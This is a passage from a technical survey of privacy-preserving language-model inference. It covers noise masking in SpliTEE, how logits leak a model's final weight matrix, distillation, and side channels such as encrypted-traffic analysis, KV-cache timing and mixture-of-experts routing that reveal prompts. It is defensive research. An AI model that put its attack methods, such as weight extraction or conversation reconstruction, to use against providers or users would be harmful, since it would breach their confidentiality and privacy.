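SpliTEE adds independent random noise to every coordinate of a hidden state x and uses each noise vector only once. The enclave prepares pairs of noise η and correction Wη in advance. During inference, it sends x + η to the GPU, which returns W(x + η), and then subtracts Wη to get Wx. This removes the noise before the next step, unlike in the repairs to shuffling described earlier.

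Batan Arachchige and colleagues choose the amount of noise using Gaussian differential privacy, which here limits how much the output can reveal about any single token in the prompt. If two prompts differ in one token, using the output to tell them apart must be at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on ε, where both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy. (The paper prints the second curve as N(0, ε), which at ε = 1 would be the same as the first.)

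The noise needs a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest possible distance between two values of x. After normalisation,

Δ ≤ 2√d × (γ₁⁴ + … + γ_d⁴)^¼,

where the γs are the learned numbers of LayerNorm. If they all equal 1, Δ is about 825 for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3,072 coordinates. At ε = 1, each coordinate has a typical size of 1 and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 825.

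So much noise causes rounding errors when the enclave subtracts it. The table shows the highest chance of correctly guessing which of the two prompts produced a single masked vector, if both are equally likely. It also shows how many of 100 test answers, each 200 tokens long, were identical to the unprotected model's. In the first row, n is the number of tokens in the prompt.

| ε | Chance of telling the prompts apart | Identical answers |
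|---|---|---|
| 1/√n (0.08 on average) | 52% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67 |
| 1 | 69% | 84 |
| 5 | 99% | 98 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 100 |

Most of the altered answers kept the same meaning. Even at the lowest ε, their average similarity to the originals was 96%.

These values of ε cover only one masked vector. If the GPU receives k vectors, the total budget is √k × ε. Batan Arachchige and colleagues count one vector per token, which gives a budget of 10 for a 100-token prompt at ε = 1. They acknowledge that a full count should include every layer, every offloaded step and every generated token, but this would require overwhelming noise. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with three masked inputs each, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,400 masked vectors and a budget of about 92. A 200-token answer raises it to about 160. At that level, differential privacy gives no useful guarantee,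 though this doesn't mean that an attacker could read the prompt.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore also rely on an attack test. They trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct prompts from masked values in the first layer. Without noise, it recovered about 70% of the tokens. At ε = 1, its output had less overlap with the true prompt than two unrelated prompts have with each other. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at ε = 2,500.

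The attack probably failed at ε = 1,000 more because the attacker was weak than because of the noise. The noise at that setting has a standard deviation of about 0.8 per coordinate, while the normalised vectors of two unrelated tokens are about 78 apart, so looking up the nearest entry in the embedding table should identify nearly every token. At ε = 1, the noise is about 1,000 times larger and would defeat this lookup.

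Averaging k copies of the same prompt divides the noise by √k, so repeated queries weaken the mask. At ε = 1, the lookup would start to work after about 10,000 copies, or fewer if the attacker combined several layers. Known prompts help the attacker much less, because the masks are independent and the definition already allows for an attacker who knows every other token.

Slalom, an earlier system by Tramèr and Boneh, has a stronger guarantee. It converts hidden states to whole numbers and adds masks using arithmetic that wraps around, as in secret sharing, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the prompt. With ideal random masks, neither repeated queries nor known prompts weaken this protection. Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom to language models, rounding its inputs and weights to 8 bits. They found that SpliTEE was up to 43% faster and that none of Slalom's 100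 answers matched the original model's. Greater precision would probably fix the mismatch but make Slalom slower, since PUMA also encodes values as whole numbers and keeps LLaMA's output unchanged with 18 bits after the binary point.

SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU on average, compared with 14 times for the whole model in the Intel enclave. With Qwen3-4B and 800 generated tokens, the average time per prompt fell from 83 seconds to at most 36. These times exclude the preparation, in which the enclave has to calculate every Wη itself because doing so on the GPU would reveal the noise. SpliTEE therefore does much of the slow work in advance rather than removing it, so a service that is busy around the clock would gain much less. The prepared numbers also take up roughly 4 MB per token for Llama-3.2-3B, or almost 1 GB for a 200-token summary. A GPU with its own enclave avoids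 both problems and loses much less speed.

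## What answers, message sizes and timing reveal in every design

Even a perfect protocol has to give the hospital its answers, and those answers contain information about the firm's weights. A user who receives full logits, for example, can work out the model's last matrix within minutes, up to an unknown linear transformation. The cloud company and anyone watching the network can also learn something about the notes from the size and timing of messages. Observers can often recognise the topic of a chatbot conversation from its encrypted traffic alone. Returning only tokens and sending answers in larger pieces reduces these leaks, but removes some features and slows responses.

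### Why the security proofs don't cover these leaks

The simulation standard described earlier allows the hospital to learn anything that its answers reveal. *EncFormer* (2026), on a protocol between a user and a single company, contains a typical proof that nothing leaks "beyond the prescribed output". If the prescribed output is a list of logits, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that need only logits.

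The proofs usually treat prompt length as public too. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explicitly makes no claim to hide metadata. Timing is outside the security model, because a party's view contains the messages but not when they arrived. Someone who taps the hospital's internet connection isn't a party to the protocol, so the proof has no simulator for them.

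### Working out the last matrix from logits

The output matrix Wc turns d numbers into s logits, and s is usually much larger than d. Suppose d is 2, the vocabulary is the toy one from earlier, and the rows of Wc are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). Three prompts then give the following logits:

| Secret hidden state | no | chest | pain | fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
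| 2, −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The third row of logits is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, so the hospital learns that d is 2. In general, n prompts give a matrix of logits HWc, where H contains the n hidden states. The rank of HWc, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, can't exceed d.

From the first two rows, the hospital also learns Wc multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. It can't remove that matrix using logits alone, because a model with a different Wc and hidden states changed to match would produce the same logits.

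Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on five OpenAI models. Because of rounding errors, real rows are never exact combinations of each other, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width for all five models. They also recovered the last matrix of two of them, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak.

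OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, so Carlini and colleagues had to collect each row piece by piece. They used the interface's option to raise the scores of chosen tokens, moving four at a time into the top five and comparing them with the token that was already the most likely. This took millions of queries.

STIP's user gets a full row with every token. For LLaMA2-7B, slightly more than 4,096 rows are enough, and collecting them takes about two minutes at 30 milliseconds per token. In the longer preprint, Yuan and colleagues apply softmax to the output, but this gives no protection because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant in each row, which the user can remove by subtracting the row's average.

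The last matrix contains only about 2% of LLaMA2-7B's weights, and STIP's user already has the embedding table. The leak matters more in Centaur, which was designed to keep that table from the user. Models like GPT-2 use the same matrix for input and output, so their logits expose the table up to a linear transformation. PermLLM shuffles the logits for this reason.

Logits also help identify the model the firm started from. Finlayson and colleagues showed that one full output can reveal which model produced it. If the firm fine-tuned an open-weight model without changing Wc, the hospital could recognise the public matrix and use it to calculate the exact final hidden state for each of its prompts.

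### How much further can a user get?

Most models normalise the hidden state just before the last matrix, which places it on a sphere. The matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who finds the ellipsoid's shape knows the matrix up to a rotation. The same three researchers tested this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), on a model with one million weights and a width of 64. The predictions were highly accurate, but the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the width, and the computing time with its sixth power. They estimated that collecting the data for a 70-billion-weight model would cost $16 million at OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo prices, and that the calculation would take thousands of years.

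For a model with a width of 4,096, an attacker needs about 8.4 million rows of logits, which STIP would deliver in three days. The calculation would still be impractical unless someone finds a faster method.

Earlier layers are harder to recover, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In a toy model from Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), an attacker could not determine 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix. The number was so high because the inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions. An attacker wouldn't need those weights, since they had no effect on the answers.

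A user may be able to predict the model's outputs without finding its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged logits from many prompts and continuations in one large matrix and found that it was also close to low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, including nonsensical ones. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property from its logits. But the proof requires the error of the low-rank approximation to shrink much faster as the rank increases than it did in the model they measured. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a model with eight million weights, produced sentences such as "One day was a little girl".

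### Copying behaviour by training on answers

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copying a model's performance on some set of tasks and reproducing its behaviour on every input. Distillation usually aims for the first. A competitor that wants to match the firm's model at summarising medical notes can send that model thousands of notes and train its own model on the summaries. The competitor's model ends up with different weights, and possibly a different architecture, but summarises notes about as well.

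This works with text alone, so every design that returns useful answers allows it. Logits make it more efficient because they show the model's score for every possible next token, not only the chosen one. The attack on PermLLM's shuffled activations, by contrast, recovers most of the actual weights.

Slow protocols unintentionally limit distillation. If a competitor needs 100,000 summaries of 200 tokens each, generating them with STIP would take about a week over a wired connection. With PUMA, it would take about a century at nine hours per summary, though the competitor could run many copies of the protocol at once.

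As with the attack on PermLLM, the firm can't see the prompts, so it can't use them to identify someone copying the model. A cap on requests would also restrict honest hospitals with many patients.

### Returning tokens instead of logits

| Design | What the user receives | Does it expose the last matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| STIP | Full logits | Yes, up to a linear change |
| Centaur | Full output | Yes, up to a linear change |
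| PUMA and similar systems | Whatever the parties agree to reveal | Only if they reveal logits |
| PermLLM | Logits in a new secret order each time, and the number of the chosen token | Not by this method |
| Whole model in an enclave | Whatever the software returns, usually text | Only if it returns scores |

STIP could close this leak by having the server, which already holds the shuffled logits, pick the next token and send only its shuffled position. The user can decode that position with πc. For LLaMA2-7B, this would replace about 64 KB of data per token with a few bytes. However, the user could no longer choose tokens by its own rules, and the server would know for certain which position was chosen.

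In PUMA, the servers would have to find the highest of 32,000 secret-shared scores, which takes almost 32,000 comparisons. This would add a modest amount of work, since LLaMA-7B already evaluates its activation function about 350,000 times per token, and each evaluation needs several comparisons.

Users who can adjust a model's token scores, or logits, can recover them even if the interface returns only tokens. Carlini and colleagues did this by raising a token's score until the model chose it and recording how much they had to add. Their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit. A provider can offer a list of forbidden tokens instead of adjustable scores, but some customers use the adjustments to control the format or style of their answers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. By October 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only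 major commercial provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

Other defences are weaker. A cap of 4,096 output tokens would stop the attack on STIP, but it would also cut the hospital off after about 20 summaries. Noise makes the recovered matrix less accurate but doesn't hide its width. Khilar's toy attack found the width even when the noise was as large as the logits. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2's width look like 1,024 instead of 768 by adding dimensions filled with noise, but the true matrix is still part of what an attacker recovers.

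Keeping logits private also protects prompts. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the 20 highest logits can reveal details of an input that nobody asked about. If the hospital sends another company a summary and the summary's logits, it may disclose more about the patient than the summary contains.

### Counting tokens

STIP's server receives one row of numbers per token, so it knows the exact length of every note. An outsider can work out the length from the size of the encrypted traffic. With LLaMA2-7B and two bytes per number, each token takes 8 KB, so a 4.1 MB message contains a note of about 500 tokens. PUMA's traffic also grows with prompt length.

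The server or an observer can also learn the length of the answer by counting rounds of messages, because STIP, Centaur and PermLLM exchange messages for every generated token. The length can give away the content when an application has few possible answers. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which the number of output tokens revealed the target language of a translation or the result of a classification. If a hospital's system writes "no further action" for healthy patients and a paragraph for the others, anyone who can count tokens can tell whether a patient is healthy.

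Designs that send vectors reveal less through message size than an ordinary chatbot does, because their messages are the same size whichever token comes next. A chatbot that streams text one token at a time sends a shorter message for "no" than for "chest", and encryption does not hide the difference. An enclave that streams its answers as text has the same problem, even if nobody can read its memory.

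### Recognising topics in encrypted traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested how much an observer can learn from the sizes and timing of a chatbot's messages. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the sensitive topic. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Guessing would score about 46%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 models, and its lowest score on any model was 71%.

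McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an observer would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because, judging by their other figures, each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm would have reduced the share of correct alarms from 100% to less than 5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution in interpreting these results.

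They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each message |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake messages between real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, while several other companies declined.

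Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to reconstruct whole conversations from their traffic. The attacker is an ordinary user of the same application who first records the traffic of many conversations with known text. A language model then uses the recordings most similar to the victim's traffic to guess what the victim wrote and received. On medical conversations, the reconstructions scored about 80% for prompts and 65% for answers. These scores average measures of characters, phrases and meaning, so they aren't the share of words recovered. Medical prompts with a similar format are also easier to guess. The attack worked on several services that already grouped or padded their messages, and only one of the seven arrangements examined had full protection.

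Traffic can also reveal which model is in use. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open-weight models. Their classifier correctly identified the model 97.7% of the time and the prompt category, out of six, 76.7% of the time. The attacker had a list of every possible model and category, and each category contained only ten prompts, so real traffic would be harder to classify.

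### Caches shared between users

Other users can also learn from timing. Many servers reuse the KV cache of a recent prompt when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the first token arrive sooner. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes how an attacker can submit a guess and use the response time to tell whether someone else recently sent the same text.

*Mirage* (2026) delays the first token when requests look like such an attack, so that a reused prompt takes as long as a new one. It shifts the rest of the answer by the same amount, because a burst of delayed tokens would reveal the delay. Delays with less overhead left timing differences that an attacker could still exploit. A provider can also keep a separate cache for each hospital, but then the server has to process shared instructions again for each one.

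### Expert choices in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral activate different specialised blocks, or experts, depending on the token and its context. A server that sees only which experts were active can therefore reconstruct the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed this on gpt-oss-20b, which chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible choices and the vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens, so the choices in a few layers could in principle be enough to identify a token. They trained a network on the expert choices for 100 million tokens of web text, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. The attacker saw the choices in all 24 layers and could train on expert choices from the same model. They did not test longer passages systematically.

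Renumbering the experts wouldn't hide which ones are chosen from the operator of STIP's server for long, because the operator could open a user account, submit its own text and learn the new numbers. If the model runs in an enclave, the operator might infer the choices from hardware activity. *MoEcho* (2025) describes four ways to do this on ordinary processors and GPUs. The choices can also expose the model provider's training data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies how to use them to tell whether a particular text was in a provider's private fine-tuning set.

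The surest fix is to run every expert for every token and discard the unwanted results. For gpt-oss-20b, this would multiply the expert computation by eight. *SecureRouter* (2026) instead keeps the choice secret-shared and fetches the chosen weights with oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides which item the receiver takes. Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest adding randomness to the choices or dummy work to the hardware, but they haven't measured the overhead. In their tests, corrupting some of the observed choices made the reconstruction less accurate but didn't prevent it.

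### The cost of hiding length and timing

The hospital can hide the length of its notes by padding them to a few standard sizes. If it pads a 300-token note to 512 tokens, the model processes about 70% more input. The hospital can also extend every answer to a fixed length. Adding 80 dummy tokens takes about 2.4 seconds with STIP, nine minutes with Centaur and three and a half hours with PUMA. The dummy tokens hide the answer's real length from outsiders but not from STIP's server, which can recognise the end-of-answer token because it always has the same position in the shuffled logits.

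A simpler option for an enclave is to finish the answer, pad it to a standard size and send it in one piece. This hides the sizes and timing of individual tokens. The time until the answer arrives still reveals roughly how long it was, unless the enclave also holds it until a fixed time after the request. Someone chatting with an assistant would notice the delay, but a 200-token summary takes less than three seconds, and a hospital that processes its notes overnight doesn't need to see the text as it is generated.
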